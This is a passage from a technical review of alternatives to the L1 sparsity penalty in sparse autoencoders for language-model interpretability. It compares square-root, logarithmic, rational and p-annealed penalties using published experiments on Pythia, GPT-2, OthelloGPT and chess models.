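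Candès and colleagues warn that a smaller $\epsilon$ makes their algorithm more likely to stop at a poor local minimum. They start from the plain L1 solution and set $\epsilon$ slightly below the expected size of the non-zero entries. Chartrand smooths the Lp penalty near zero by replacing $|u|$ with $\sqrt{u^2 + \epsilon^2}$ where $|u|$ would cause division by zero, and reduces $\epsilon$ by 5% every 100 steps. Neither method guarantees finding the global minimum, but both let the large entries emerge before the penalty becomes very steep near zero.

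An infinite slope can cause other problems for a solver. Kanzow and Krüger compared MCP with the square root on 30 problems of choosing a small portfolio from 200 assets, and their method gave significantly better results with MCP. With the square root, the variables that enforce the constraints appeared to grow without bound in many cases.

$J$ can be convex, with a single minimum, even when the penalty is nonconvex. The halved squared error has a second derivative of 1, so $J$ stays convex as long as the penalty's second derivative, $\lambda\varphi''(f)$, never goes below $-1$. MCP satisfies this for $m \ge 1$ and SCAD for $a \ge 2$, which is why neither shows a jump in the example.

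A gentler tanh can also satisfy the condition. Its largest value of $-\varphi''$ is about $0.77c^2$, and a single minimum with threshold 1 requires $\lambda = 1/c$, so $c$ can be at most about 1.3. With $c$ at this limit, $z = 3$ still gives 2.998, but $z = 1.5$, which is nearer the threshold, gives 1.40 instead of 1.50. The logarithm shrinks large values more under the same restriction. It needs $\epsilon \ge 1$, and with $\epsilon = 1$ it gives 2.73 at $z = 3$. The square root cannot satisfy the condition with any coefficient, because its slope falls infinitely fast at zero.

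The convexity condition is stricter when latents overlap. Zhang requires the penalty's concavity to stay below the smallest eigenvalue of the matrix of inner products for any set of predictors that might be active together. For two latents whose directions have a cosine of 0.8, that eigenvalue is 0.2, so MCP needs $m > 5$ and shrinkage continues to at least five times the threshold instead of ending just above it. An SAE has more latents than dimensions, so the eigenvalue is zero for large enough sets. No choice of $m$ therefore makes the whole problem convex, and the guarantee can hold only among small sets of active latents.

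Local minima also multiply across latents. If each of $d$ latents can settle on or off independently, there are $2^d$ combinations. Lu and colleagues prove that an SAE loss can have this many local minima on a single input when the decoder has $d$ fixed orthogonal directions with learnable lengths. Their result covers every concave, non-decreasing penalty, including L1, because learning the lengths already makes the problem nonconvex. SAEs thus have this difficulty even under L1, and a steeper penalty adds to it.

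## Square-root and logarithmic penalties

The simplest replacement for L1 changes only the penalty function applied to the activations, usually to a square root or a logarithm. Both functions keep rising with the activation, so neither removes shrinkage completely, although the one-latent calculation suggests that they should remove most of it.

### The square root on Pythia-70M

*Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features* (Riggs and Brinkmann, 2024) was motivated by weak activations that were hard to interpret. When 20 latents were active on an input, the strongest five or so made sense, and the rest made less sense the weaker their activations were. For example, one latent responded mostly to apostrophes, but many of its weak activations were on unrelated tokens.

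They first tried deleting weak activations after training. Setting every activation below one global threshold to zero worked better than using a separate threshold for each latent or dropping a fixed number of latents per input. The global threshold halved L0 and raised the language model's cross-entropy by about 0.08. If the weak activations had only modelled noise, deleting them should have increased the squared error without changing the cross-entropy. Both increased, so the weak activations contain at least some information that the language model uses.

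When a penalty discourages weak activations during training, the SAE can move the information they carry to other latents. Lucia Quirke trained SAEs with $\sum_i \sqrt{f_i}$ in place of the L1 penalty $\sum_i f_i$, and Riggs and Brinkmann compared them with L1 SAEs. The inputs came from the residual stream (the running sum of layer outputs) at layer 3 of Pythia-70M-deduped. The SAEs had four times as many latents as input dimensions and were trained on 400 million tokens, without any method for reviving dead latents.

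Over most of the frontier, the square root gave lower squared error and cross-entropy than L1 at equal L0, but it became worse than L1 at an L0 of around 15. One possible reason is the barrier near zero. Under the square root, a latent moves towards zero from any activation below roughly $(\lambda/2z)^2$, even if it should be strongly active. This range grows with the square of the coefficient, and a low L0 requires a high coefficient.

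The largest improvement was in the ratio of the reconstruction's norm to the input's norm, which fits the prediction of less shrinkage. Cosine similarity between input and reconstruction also improved. Rescaling the whole reconstruction can't change its direction, so this gain must come from better relative magnitudes, a better choice of latents or better decoder directions.

On a few inputs that Riggs and Brinkmann inspected, the median activation was 0.43 with the square-root penalty and 0.28 with L1. This is weaker evidence about shrinkage, because the median also rises if the penalty only removes weak latents. For example, dropping the two weakest of the activations 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 raises the median from 0.3 to 0.6 without changing the other three.

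The square-root SAEs also had more latents that were active on fewer than one token in 100,000. Researchers at Anthropic had found that such rare latents were usually uninterpretable. However, the frequencies came from a sample of 100,000 tokens, so the cutoff corresponds to a single activation, and the sample is too small to distinguish a rare latent from a dead one.

The cross-entropy figures are unusually high, around 5.0 rather than the expected 3.5, because most of the evaluation text started in the middle of a document and Pythia-70M-deduped predicts such text badly. SAEs trained on the non-deduplicated version of the model had similar cosine similarities and norm ratios, so this problem probably does not explain the improvement in reconstruction.

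Riggs and Brinkmann also tried the fourth root, which did worse than the square root. Harder optimisation is a more plausible explanation than greater shrinkage. In the one-latent problem with a threshold of 1, a latent with $z = 3$ moves towards zero from any activation below 0.015 under the fourth root, compared with 0.008 under the square root. Greater shrinkage is an unlikely cause because the fourth root reduces $z = 3$ to 2.94, while the square root reduces it to 2.84. The experiment does not test whether optimisation was the cause, and a poorly chosen coefficient could also have produced the result.

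### The scale of the activations

The square root of $f$ is larger than $f$ below 1 and smaller above 1. Riggs and Brinkmann note that this crossing point is arbitrary with respect to the activations. Shrinkage depends more on the penalty's slope than on its value. The slope of $\sqrt{f}$ is $1/(2\sqrt{f})$, which falls below L1's slope of 1 at $f = 1/4$. With the same coefficient, an activation of 0.5 therefore adds more to the loss under the square root than under L1, but shrinks less.

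Whether most activations lie above or below the crossing depends on their scale. If the language model's activations are ten times larger and the decoder columns still have length one, the latents need activations ten times larger to reconstruct them. The scale of the model's activations differs between layers. *Normalizing Sparse Autoencoders* identifies an inconsistency in the SAE loss across layers and proposes a method that weakens the correlation between the norm of the model's activations and that of the latents' activations.

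As a way to move the crossing, Riggs and Brinkmann suggest $\sqrt{0.1f}$. But $\sqrt{0.1f}$ is just $0.316\sqrt{f}$, so this is the same penalty with a smaller coefficient. The general case follows from writing the input as $x = a x'$ and the activations as $f = a f'$, ignoring the decoder bias, which rescales in the same way:

$$\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i^p = a^2 \Big( \lVert x' - \hat{x}' \rVert_2^2 + \lambda a^{p-2} \sum_i f_i'^{\,p} \Big).$$

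Scaling the activations by a factor $a$ has the same effect as multiplying the coefficient $\lambda$ by $a^{p-2}$. Getting the same SAE on activations ten times larger therefore requires multiplying $\lambda$ by 10 for L1, about 32 for the square root and about 56 for the fourth root. A coefficient from one layer can be badly wrong for another, and the correction depends on $p$.

Once the coefficient is retuned, however, the units no longer matter. If L1 and the square root have the same threshold $T$, their slopes are equal at $2T/27$, or about $0.07T$, whatever the scale. The dependence on scale therefore undermines comparisons at equal $\lambda$, but not comparisons of frontiers at equal L0, such as the one on Pythia.

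### The infinite slope at zero

The square root's slope tends to infinity as the activation approaches zero. In theory, this has no effect on a latent that is already off, because an inactive ReLU has slope zero and passes no gradient to the encoder. But a program that computes the gradient by multiplying the penalty's infinite slope by the ReLU's zero slope gets NaN (not a number), and a single NaN can spoil the whole update.

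A common fix is to replace $\sqrt{f}$ with $\sqrt{f + \epsilon} - \sqrt{\epsilon}$ for a small positive $\epsilon$. The slope at zero is then $1/(2\sqrt{\epsilon})$, which is 500 for $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$. Subtracting $\sqrt{\epsilon}$ keeps the penalty at zero for an inactive latent and does not change the gradient. Another fix is to compute the penalty only over active latents. This avoids the invalid product but still leaves very large gradients on tiny activations, such as a slope of 5,000 at $f = 10^{-8}$.

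With $\epsilon$ added, the penalty is no longer a pure power, so its shape depends on the scale of the activations. The effect is negligible if $\epsilon$ is much smaller than the activations that matter.

### What epsilon does in the logarithm

The constant $\epsilon$ matters much more in the logarithmic penalty. This penalty appears in sources as either $\log(f + \epsilon)$ or $\log(1 + f/\epsilon)$, which differ by a constant and so have the same gradient. When the activation is well above $\epsilon$, each doubling adds about $0.69\lambda$ to the penalty.

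A small $\epsilon$ penalizes even very weak activations heavily. With $\epsilon = 10^{-4}$, an activation of 0.01 incurs half the penalty of an activation of 1, compared with 4% when $\epsilon = 0.1$. The smaller value also makes the slope at zero, $\lambda/\epsilon$, a thousand times larger at the same $\lambda$.

Here $\epsilon$ must change by the same factor as the activations when their units change, and retuning $\lambda$ alone is not enough. Suppose $\epsilon = 0.1$ suits a layer whose threshold is 1, and the same $\epsilon$ is used for a layer whose activations are ten times smaller. Even with $\lambda$ retuned, the penalty has the shape that $\epsilon = 1$ would give in the original layer. An ideal activation of three times the threshold then shrinks by 9% instead of 2%.

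### The logarithm compared with L1

Lu and colleagues trained SAEs with both penalties as baselines for their own method, a modified variational autoencoder. They used synthetic data, so they knew how many dimensions each input required. The simpler dataset contained 500,000 points from three 4-dimensional linear subspaces in a 40-dimensional space. The SAEs had 20 latents, a four-layer encoder and a linear decoder. SAEs trained with the log penalty used 8 active dimensions on each subspace, while those trained with L1 used 10, 11 and 8. All the models had negligible reconstruction errors.

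The log penalty therefore did better here but still used twice as many dimensions as necessary. Part of the difference may be because the experiment used the same coefficient for both penalties instead of matching their thresholds.

The log penalty's advantage over L1 disappeared on a harder dataset with four curved surfaces of 5, 5, 10 and 10 dimensions. The log penalty used 15, 28, 39 and 31 active dimensions (113 in total), while L1 used 20, 26, 39 and 29 (114 in total).

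The correct number of dimensions is unknown for real data, so Lu and colleagues tuned the coefficients to give similar reconstruction errors and compared how many dimensions were active. The datasets were handwritten digits (MNIST), images of clothing (Fashion-MNIST), activations of a Pythia model and text embeddings of Yelp reviews.

| Data | L1: error | L1: active dimensions | Log: error | Log: active dimensions |
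|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10.4 | 19.1 | 9.84 | 18.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 8.69 | 19.0 | 8.95 | 17.8 |
| Pythia activations | 46.2 | 38.2 | 45.1 | 58.2 |
| Yelp embeddings | 0.224 | 61.9 | 0.230 | 56.0 |

MNIST was the only dataset where the log penalty improved both error and the number of dimensions used. On Fashion-MNIST and the Yelp embeddings, it used fewer dimensions but had a slightly larger error. On the Pythia activations, its error was 2% lower but it used 52% more dimensions, so this pair of results cannot show which penalty has the better frontier. A TopK SAE reached the same error of 45.1 with 30 active latents, so the log penalty was far from the best available result.

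To count the active dimensions in the table, Lu and colleagues split the latents' values into two groups at the boundary that minimizes the average variance within the groups. They count a latent as active if it falls in the group with larger values, so the count is not L0. On the image data, where the values are heavy-tailed, they apply this rule to the logarithms of the activations.

Applying the rule to raw values or to their logarithms can give very different counts of active dimensions. For six activations of 8, 6, 1, 0.8, 0.01 and 0.01, the rule puts the boundary below 6 on the raw values and counts two active dimensions. On the logarithms, it puts the boundary below 0.8 and counts four. L0 is six because all the activations are nonzero.

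The penalty also affects how well the rule works. In histograms of the MNIST latents, Lu and colleagues found a clear gap between large and small values under the log penalty but not under L1. This is direct evidence that the log penalty separates active latents from inactive ones more sharply. The count of active latents is therefore well defined for the log SAE, but for the L1 SAE it depends heavily on where the boundary is placed.

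The SAEs trained on Pythia activations also differed from ordinary SAEs in having only 300 latents for 512 dimensions. The shape of the log penalty is uncertain because the paper gives a value for the small constant $\epsilon$, $10^{-4}$, only for an illustrative one-dimensional plot.

The L1 baseline was not the standard one either. Lu and colleagues close the scaling loophole by penalizing the squared decoder weights instead of fixing the column lengths. Let $R$ be the average of $f\lVert d\rVert$, the size of a latent's contribution, with a linear decoder. For a given $R$, the length of the column affects only the two penalties:

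$$\lambda_1 \frac{R}{\lVert d \rVert} + \lambda_2 \lVert d \rVert^2.$$

At the column length that minimizes it, this sum is $3\lambda_2^{1/3}(\lambda_1 R/2)^{2/3}$. The total penalty grows as the two-thirds power of a latent's average contribution, even though the penalty on the activations is L1. Latents that contribute more have longer columns and a lower penalty per unit of contribution. The comparison is therefore between a logarithmic penalty and an L1 penalty that already favours a few strong latents over many weak ones.

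### The logarithm in Matryoshka SAEs

Nabeshima (2024) used a log penalty for a different purpose in *Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, which addresses feature absorption. In feature absorption, a specific latent replaces a general one on some of the inputs the general one should cover. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent responded to female names and words such as "she". In an SAE with 1,000 latents, the corresponding latent often stayed off for "Lily" and "Sue", which had their own latents. A Matryoshka SAE discourages this by summing reconstruction losses over nested groups of latents, so that the general latents must also reconstruct the input without the specific ones.

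Nabeshima used a log sparsity loss for both the Matryoshka SAEs and the ordinary SAEs in the comparison, choosing it over L1 to make them more comparable to SAEs with square-root or tanh penalties. A controller adjusted the penalty's strength to reach a target L0 of 15, 30 or 60, which avoids choosing a coefficient for each penalty shape. The SAEs had 25,000 latents and were trained on 100 million tokens from a small four-layer model trained on children's stories.

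At equal L0, a Matryoshka SAE often reconstructed about as well as an ordinary SAE 40% as large. Both used the same kind of penalty, so this result measures the effect of nesting and does not compare the logarithm with L1.

The ordinary SAEs show that a log penalty does not prevent absorption, because merging a general feature and a specific one into a single latent still lowers the penalty. Suppose the two features have orthogonal directions and each has strength 3. Two separate latents have activations of 3 and 3, while one latent that points in the combined direction has an activation of 4.24 and reconstructs the input equally well. With the matched coefficients from the one-latent example, merging reduces the penalty from 6 to 4.24 under L1, from 1.88 to 1.12 under the square root and from 1.50 to 0.83 under the logarithm. The absolute reduction is smaller for the two concave penalties.

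Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) independently developed Matryoshka SAEs in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka SAEs*. Their SAEs keep a fixed number of the largest activations across each batch instead of using a log penalty. They say this variant of TopK usually gives much better reconstruction than a sparsity penalty.

### A rational approximation to the count

Farrell (2024), in *Experiments with an alternative method to promote sparsity in sparse autoencoders*, approximated L0 with a simple fraction:

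$$\varphi(f) = \frac{f}{f + \epsilon}.$$

The function $f/(f+\epsilon)$ is zero at $f = 0$, reaches one half at $f = \epsilon$ and approaches 1 for large activations, whereas the logarithm grows without bound. The function equals the activation times its weight in the reweighted L1 method of Candès and colleagues. Their method holds the weight fixed during each round, but Farrell differentiates through it, so the slope, $\epsilon/(f+\epsilon)^2$, falls faster than the logarithm's.

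The full training loss had a third term that penalizes latents for being active too rarely:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{MSE} + \lambda_0 \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\sum_i \frac{f_{b,i}}{f_{b,i} + \epsilon} + \lambda_{\min} \sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\log_{10} s_{\min} - \log_{10} s_i\big).$$

Here $B$ is the number of inputs in a batch and $s_i$ is the approximate share of tokens on which latent $i$ is active. The third term is zero for a latent whose frequency exceeds $s_{\min}$ and grows as the frequency falls below it. One batch of 4,096 tokens is too small to estimate very low frequencies, so Farrell took the value of $s_i$ from an average over many training steps and its gradient from the current batch.

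The experiments used the residual stream at layer 1 of GPT-2 small, with $\epsilon = 0.2$, $s_{\min} = 10^{-5}$ and $\lambda_{\min} = 10^{-6}$. The reference was an existing L1 SAE by Joseph Bloom, trained with ghost gradients, a method that gives dead latents an artificial gradient to revive them. Farrell kept the learning rate, number of latents, batch size and number of steps the same, and varied $\lambda_0$:

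| SAE | L0 | Squared error | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 reference | 14.60 | 0.00110 | 3,777 |
| $\lambda_0 = 3 \times 10^{-5}$ | 19.34 | 0.00070 | 79 |
| $\lambda_0 = 3.5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 16.94 | 0.00074 | 86 |
| $\lambda_0 = 5 \times 10^{-5}$ | 13.76 | 0.00078 | 94 |
| $\lambda_0 = 7 \times 10^{-5}$ | 10.95 | 0.00087 | 161 |
| $\lambda_0 = 9 \times 10^{-5}$ | 9.27 | 0.00093 | 218 |

Three of the five SAEs had lower L0 and lower error than the reference. The one closest to the reference in sparsity, with $\lambda_0 = 5 \times 10^{-5}$, had 6% fewer active latents and about 30% less error.

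The new penalty cannot account for all of this improvement, because the reference had thousands more dead latents and therefore less usable capacity. Farrell reports informal ablations of both terms. Without the third term, at least half the latents often died, which made the error a few times higher, much as with L1 alone. With the third term and an ordinary L1 penalty in place of the fraction, the error was similar to that of the new SAEs, but L0 was about twice as high.

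Most of the reduction in error seems to come from preventing dead latents, while the shape of the penalty roughly halves L0 at a similar error. The second comparison is the best evidence in these experiments for the fraction over L1, although it is reported without a table or a full sweep of coefficients.

Farrell also removed the bias that the encoder subtracts from its input, because the new loss did not work well with it. Removing it from the L1 setup with ghost gradients brought little improvement, so this change probably explains little of the difference.

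Choosing $\epsilon$ involves the same trade-off as with the logarithm. With $\epsilon = 0.05$ the final error was very slightly lower, but training required more tokens. Farrell raised the possibility of starting with a larger $\epsilon$ and reducing it as the SAE becomes sparser, which is similar to lowering $p$ during training. A tanh penalty worked reasonably well but gave a worse combination of L0 and error than the fraction.

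Three other variations worked to some extent, but no better than the chosen loss: penalizing the squared distance from a target L0, giving each latent a target frequency, and penalizing frequencies above a maximum. Starting with a negative encoder bias produced sparsity sooner, but the final SAE was slightly worse. At a high learning rate, the loss term meant to prevent dead latents could turn a rare latent into a very frequent one.

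The new SAEs also contained some dense latents that the reference lacked. With $\lambda_0 = 7 \times 10^{-5}$, seven latents were active on more than 20% of tokens. Several responded to position in the text, such as the first three tokens or the last one, and another to short prepositions. Farrell considered them reasonably interpretable after a quick inspection and did not find such latents with tanh. Tests on layers 2 and 9 gave similar improvements over L1, but Farrell did not systematically compare interpretability.

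### Smoothed counts on OthelloGPT

Another set of experiments tried alternatives to L1 on OthelloGPT, a small language model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The game provides an external test of the latents. Each square can be empty, hold the player's own piece or hold an opponent's piece, and a good SAE might have a latent for each such fact. The measure was the number of these facts, out of 180, for which some latent's activation was a good classifier, with an area under the ROC curve above 0.9. (This area is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification.)

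An SAE without a sparsity penalty had one good classifier and an L1 SAE had 29. One alternative approximated the count with a sigmoid:

$$\varphi(f) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-m(f - \delta/2)}}, \qquad m = \frac{2}{\delta}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{\eta} - 1\Big).$$

The penalty rises from $\eta$ at $f = 0$ to $1 - \eta$ at $f = \delta$. With $\eta = 0.01$, $\delta = 10$ and a coefficient of 0.7, the best SAE had 38 good classifiers.

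This penalty puts little pressure on weak activations because the sigmoid's slope is only 0.009 at zero, compared with 0.23 at its steepest point, $f = 5$. The resulting SAE was not sparse in the usual sense, since 32.6% of its activations were above 1. The higher number of classifiers may therefore reflect a denser code rather than a better approximation to L0.

Another alternative was the ratio $(\sum_i f_i)^2 / (n\sum_i f_i^2)$, where $n$ is the number of latents. If $k$ latents are active with equal strength, the ratio is $k/n$. Scaling all activations equally doesn't change the ratio, so it avoids the scaling loophole and doesn't depend on units. The rescaling argument also gives $\gamma = 1$ exactly at convergence for such a penalty. Individual activations can still be biased, because the gradient lowers those below $\sum_i f_i^2/\sum_i f_i$ and raises those above it. The best SAE with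 this ratio had only 21 good classifiers, fewer than with L1, so avoiding overall shrinkage was not enough to produce better latents.

A third loss penalized only the activations outside the $k$ largest and gave 28 good classifiers, about the same as L1. A plain TopK SAE had 34, and a version that reduced the smaller activations without deleting them had 45. These are the best results from small, informal searches over settings, and the SAEs differed in sparsity. The results may help in choosing methods for a proper comparison, but they don't show how the penalties would rank at equal L0.

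## p-annealing: from L1 towards L0 during training

A lower power should leave less shrinkage, but it also makes training harder. Riggs and Brinkmann, who kept the power fixed throughout training, got worse results from the fourth root than from the square root. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) start with L1 and gradually lower the power $p$ to 0.2, a method they call p-annealing.

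### The schedule

The penalty at training step $s$ is

$$\lambda_s \sum_i f_i(x)^{p_s}.$$

For the first 10,000 steps, $p$ stays at 1, so the penalty is ordinary L1. It then falls linearly and reaches 0.2 only at the end of training, so the SAE never settles under its final penalty. Karvonen and colleagues train on 300 million tokens in batches of 8,192, or about 36,600 steps, so the L1 phase takes up 27% of the run. $p$ drops below 0.5 around step 26,600, and for roughly the last 10,000 steps the penalty is more concave than a square root.

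They don't start with a low $p$ because a smaller $p$ makes the penalty more concave and training more likely to get stuck in a local optimum, as they saw in early experiments. L1 is easier to train with, so they use it to get near a good solution and then change the loss. They took the idea from p-continuation, a compressed-sensing technique they credit to a 2017 paper by Zheng and colleagues. Candès and colleagues follow the same principle by starting from the plain L1 solution.

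In the one-latent problem, the L1 phase protects a latent from getting trapped at the local minimum at zero. For a latent with an ideal activation of $z = 3$ and a coefficient of 1, the trap extends up to an activation of 0.000006 at $p = 0.9$, 0.028 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.034 at $p = 0.2$. It is negligible at first but almost at its full width by $p = 0.5$. A latent that L1 has already raised to an activation of 2 is far outside the trap at every stage.

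This protection covers only latents that grow early. A direction that the SAE would first learn at step 30,000 faces nearly the full barrier, as it would if the power had been low from the start.

### Adjusting the coefficient

Changing $p$ also changes the size of the penalty, so Karvonen and colleagues adjust the coefficient each time they lower the power:

$$\lambda_{s+1} = \lambda_s \,\frac{\sum_{j}\sum_i f_i(x_j)^{p_s}}{\sum_{j}\sum_i f_i(x_j)^{p_{s+1}}}.$$

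The sums over $j$ run over a queue of the most recent batches, so that one unusual batch doesn't skew $\lambda$. On those batches, the new coefficient times the new sum equals the old coefficient times the old sum, so changing $p$ does not by itself change the value of the penalty. The value can still drift afterwards, as the SAE adapts to the new penalty and its activations change.

Karvonen and colleagues also tried a constant $\lambda$. The penalty was then far too weak at the start, while $p$ was still high, and the result was worse than training with a constant $p$ throughout. This is expected if most activations are below 1, because their $p$-th powers grow as $p$ falls. For activations of 0.005, 0.05 and 0.2, the sum of the $p$-th powers is 0.255 at $p = 1$ and 1.62 at $p = 0.2$. A constant $\lambda$ that gives the right penalty at the end would therefore give a penalty 6.4 times too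 small at the start.

The update also adjusts for the scale of the language model's activations. If the activations are ten times larger, getting the same SAE requires a coefficient 10 times larger under L1 and 63 times larger at $p = 0.2$. The update supplies the additional factor of 6.3, since multiplying every $f$ by ten multiplies the ratio $\sum f / \sum f^{0.2}$ by $10^{0.8} \approx 6.3$, so only the initial coefficient needs retuning for a new layer.

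### What stays constant and what changes

Suppose three latents are active, with activations of 0.05, 0.5 and 2, and $\lambda = 1$. At $p = 1$ the penalty is their sum, 2.55. At $p = 0.2$ the three terms are 0.549, 0.871 and 1.149, totaling 2.569. Lowering $p$ from 1 to 0.2 therefore multiplies $\lambda$ by $2.55/2.569 \approx 0.99$. As long as the activations stay the same, $\lambda$ ends at the same value whether $p$ falls in one jump or in many small steps, because the intermediate sums cancel.

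The coefficient has hardly changed, but the slope at an activation $f$, $\lambda p f^{p-1}$, is now $0.199 f^{-0.8}$. If the three directions are orthogonal, the loss contains half the squared error and the starting values are the optimum under L1, then L1 has subtracted 1 from each latent, so the ideal activations are 1.05, 1.5 and 3.

| Activation under L1 | Slope at $p = 1$ | Slope at $p = 0.2$ | Ideal activation | Activation after the switch |
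|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.18 | 1.05 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 | 1.5 | 1.34 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.11 | 3 | 2.92 |

The penalty slope on the weakest latent is now more than twice as large, and gradient descent turns that latent off. The other two recover most of the activation they had lost to L1 shrinkage. Squared error falls from 3.00 to 1.13 even though one fewer latent is active. An L1 penalty just strong enough to turn off the weakest latent would leave an error of 3.31, so at equal L0 the annealed penalty gives about a third of the error.

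Annealing weakens the penalty's pull on the overall scale of the activations, even if no activation changes. For an Lp penalty with value $P$, the pull on a common scaling factor is $pP$, the same quantity as in the formula for $\gamma$. Making every activation 1% larger raises an L1 penalty by 1% but raises the penalty at $p = 0.2$ by only 0.2%. In the example, the total pull at $p = 0.2$ is $0.05 \times 2.18 + 0.5 \times 0.35 + 2 \times 0.11 = 0.51$, a fifth of the 2.55 under L1. The coefficient update holds $P$ constant, so lowering the exponent from 1 to $p$ multiplies the pull by $p$.

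By that formula, $\gamma$ starts at 0.63 in the example. Dividing the pull by five would alone raise it to 0.89, but it reaches 0.96 once the activations have adjusted, mainly because the reconstruction also becomes longer.

Sparsity can still change when the penalty's value is held constant. In the example, the ideal activation above which turning a latent on lowers the loss rises from 1 to 1.45. Latents with ideal activations between these two values can end up on or off. For instance, a latent with an ideal activation of 1.3 has an activation of 0.3 under L1. Gradient descent would increase the activation from there and keep the latent on, although turning it off would give a lower loss. The initial coefficient therefore does not determine the final L0, so one has to sweep over initial coefficients. Karvonen and colleagues use values from 0.02 to 2.

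### Board games as a test

To test whether annealing gives better latents, Karvonen and colleagues needed a setting where they could list in advance some features that a good SAE should find. They used two language models, one trained on transcripts of 16 million chess games between human players on Lichess and the other on transcripts of 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Both models have 8 layers and 512-dimensional activations. The transcripts list only moves, but linear probes (linear classifiers trained with labels) can read the position of the pieces from both models' activations. The SAEs take the residual stream after layer 6 as input.

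The candidate features are yes-or-no properties of the board. Chess has 768 of the form "a white knight is on f3", one for each of the 12 piece types on each of the 64 squares, and Othello has 128. A separate chess list contains strategic properties, such as whether a piece is pinned or which squares the opponent threatens.

Both of the paper's measures turn a latent into a classifier by counting it as on when its activation exceeds a fraction $t$ of its maximum, with $t$ between 0 and 0.9. Coverage asks how well single latents match single properties. For each property one takes the latent with the highest F1 score and then averages these scores over all properties:

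$$\mathrm{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|}\sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t}\max_{i} F_1(\phi_{i,t};\, g).$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the set of properties and $\phi_{i,t}$ is the classifier made from latent $i$. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision (how often the property holds when the latent is on) and recall (how often the latent is on when the property holds).

Board reconstruction measures how much of the position one can read from all the latents together. On 1,000 games, Karvonen and colleagues find every latent with a precision of at least 0.95 for some property. On another 1,000 games, they predict that a property holds whenever at least one of its high-precision latents is on. The score is the F1 of the predicted board, averaged over positions.

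A latent that responds only when there is a white pawn on e4 and a white knight on f3 shows how the measures differ. Its precision is high for both properties, so it helps board reconstruction. Its recall is low for each of them, so it does little for coverage. Such latents are common in the chess SAEs, and the best reconstruction scores are accordingly much higher than the best coverage scores:

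| Method | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a model with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores for random weights show that most of the signal comes from what the model has learned. Karvonen and colleagues exclude pieces that are still on their starting squares from these scores, because a chess transcript shows how far the game has progressed, and early in a game most pieces are still on those squares. An SAE on the first layer, which has very little information about the board, reaches a reconstruction score of 0.52 if these pieces count and 0.01 if they do not.

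Coverage of the strategic properties is a less clear measure of SAE quality. The best coverage for whether the player to move has a queen is 0.96 on the trained model and 0.93 on the random one, so an SAE can score well without any learned representation of the board. For forks, the figures are 0.38 and 0.07, but even a linear probe on the trained model reaches only 0.68. An average over the strategic properties therefore mixes some that are too easy with others that the model may not represent linearly.

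Shrinkage barely affects either measure. Multiplying a latent's activations by a constant multiplies its maximum by the same constant, so the classifier doesn't change. At $t = 0$ the classifier depends only on whether the latent is active, and the best $t$ for coverage was usually 0, 0.1 or 0.2. Correcting the magnitudes alone would therefore barely improve coverage, so a gain in coverage suggests that annealing led to better directions or a better choice of active latents, which refitting an L1 SAE's magnitudes afterwards could not provide.

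### Results against L1 and gated SAEs

Karvonen and colleagues trained more than 500 SAEs for each game, with 4,096 or 8,192 latents and a range of coefficients. They compared standard and gated SAEs, each with and without annealing.

Annealed standard SAEs consistently did better than those with a constant L1 penalty, both in coverage and in the trade-off between loss recovered and L0. Their coverage was comparable to that of gated SAEs without annealing. In chess, however, gated SAEs recovered more of the language model's loss than annealed standard ones. The results by method appear only in scatter plots, so the sizes of these differences are hard to state precisely.

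Coverage and loss recovered can also rank SAEs differently. SAEs with 8,192 latents looked no better than those with 4,096 on loss recovered and L0, but they scored higher on both board measures. So a method can match gated SAEs in finding the listed properties and still lose information that the language model uses for its predictions. Those predictions depend on many things besides the pieces on the board, and the board measures don't capture them.

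The comparison gave each method the same number of tokens, which favours gated SAEs. According to Karvonen and colleagues, a gated SAE uses 50% more compute per forward pass than a standard one. At equal compute, an annealed standard SAE could have trained on 450 million tokens instead of 300 million. Annealing adds very little compute, since it only requires raising the activations to two powers at each step. The finished SAE is an ordinary ReLU SAE.

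The experiments do not show how much of the gain comes from lowering $p$ gradually. The baseline uses L1 throughout training, so the comparison shows that a low final $p$ helps, at least when training reaches it by annealing. Separating the effect of the schedule from that of the penalty's shape would require a baseline with a constant low $p$, such as 0.5. The evidence for the schedule itself is the report of local optima in early experiments.

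### The measured bias

The paper also measures $\gamma$, which annealed and gated SAEs improved by similar amounts over L1. Values were in a narrow range around 0.98 for chess SAEs and around 0.80 for Othello SAEs. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that this gap reflects differences in the models or the data. They also found $\gamma$ unstable when L0 was close to zero, as expected for a ratio of two quantities that both become small.

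The text does not specify which training method gives the $\gamma$ values of 0.98 for chess and 0.80 for Othello. If they describe L1 SAEs, annealing $p$ to 0.2 at the same penalty value and reconstruction norm should raise them to about 0.996 and 0.95. If 0.80 instead describes an annealed SAE, its L1 counterpart would have a $\gamma$ of about 0.44. That would be extreme, so the first reading is more plausible for Othello. In chess, an L1 SAE would have a bias of only 2%, so correcting the scale can't improve reconstruction much. Most of any improvement there would have to come from better directions or better selection.

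These predictions are approximate for two reasons. The SAE has no time to converge at the final power, because $p$ keeps falling until the last step. The published loss for standard SAEs also uses the length of the error, $\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert_2$, without squaring it. At a stationary point of that loss, with $r$ for the reconstruction and $y$ for its target, both without the decoder bias, the rescaling argument gives

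$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{y\cdot r - \lVert r \rVert_2^2}{\lVert y - r \rVert_2}\right] = pP.$$

The fraction $p$ still appears, but each input is now weighted in inverse proportion to the length of its error, so the left side can no longer be converted exactly into $\gamma$.

### Annealing a gated SAE

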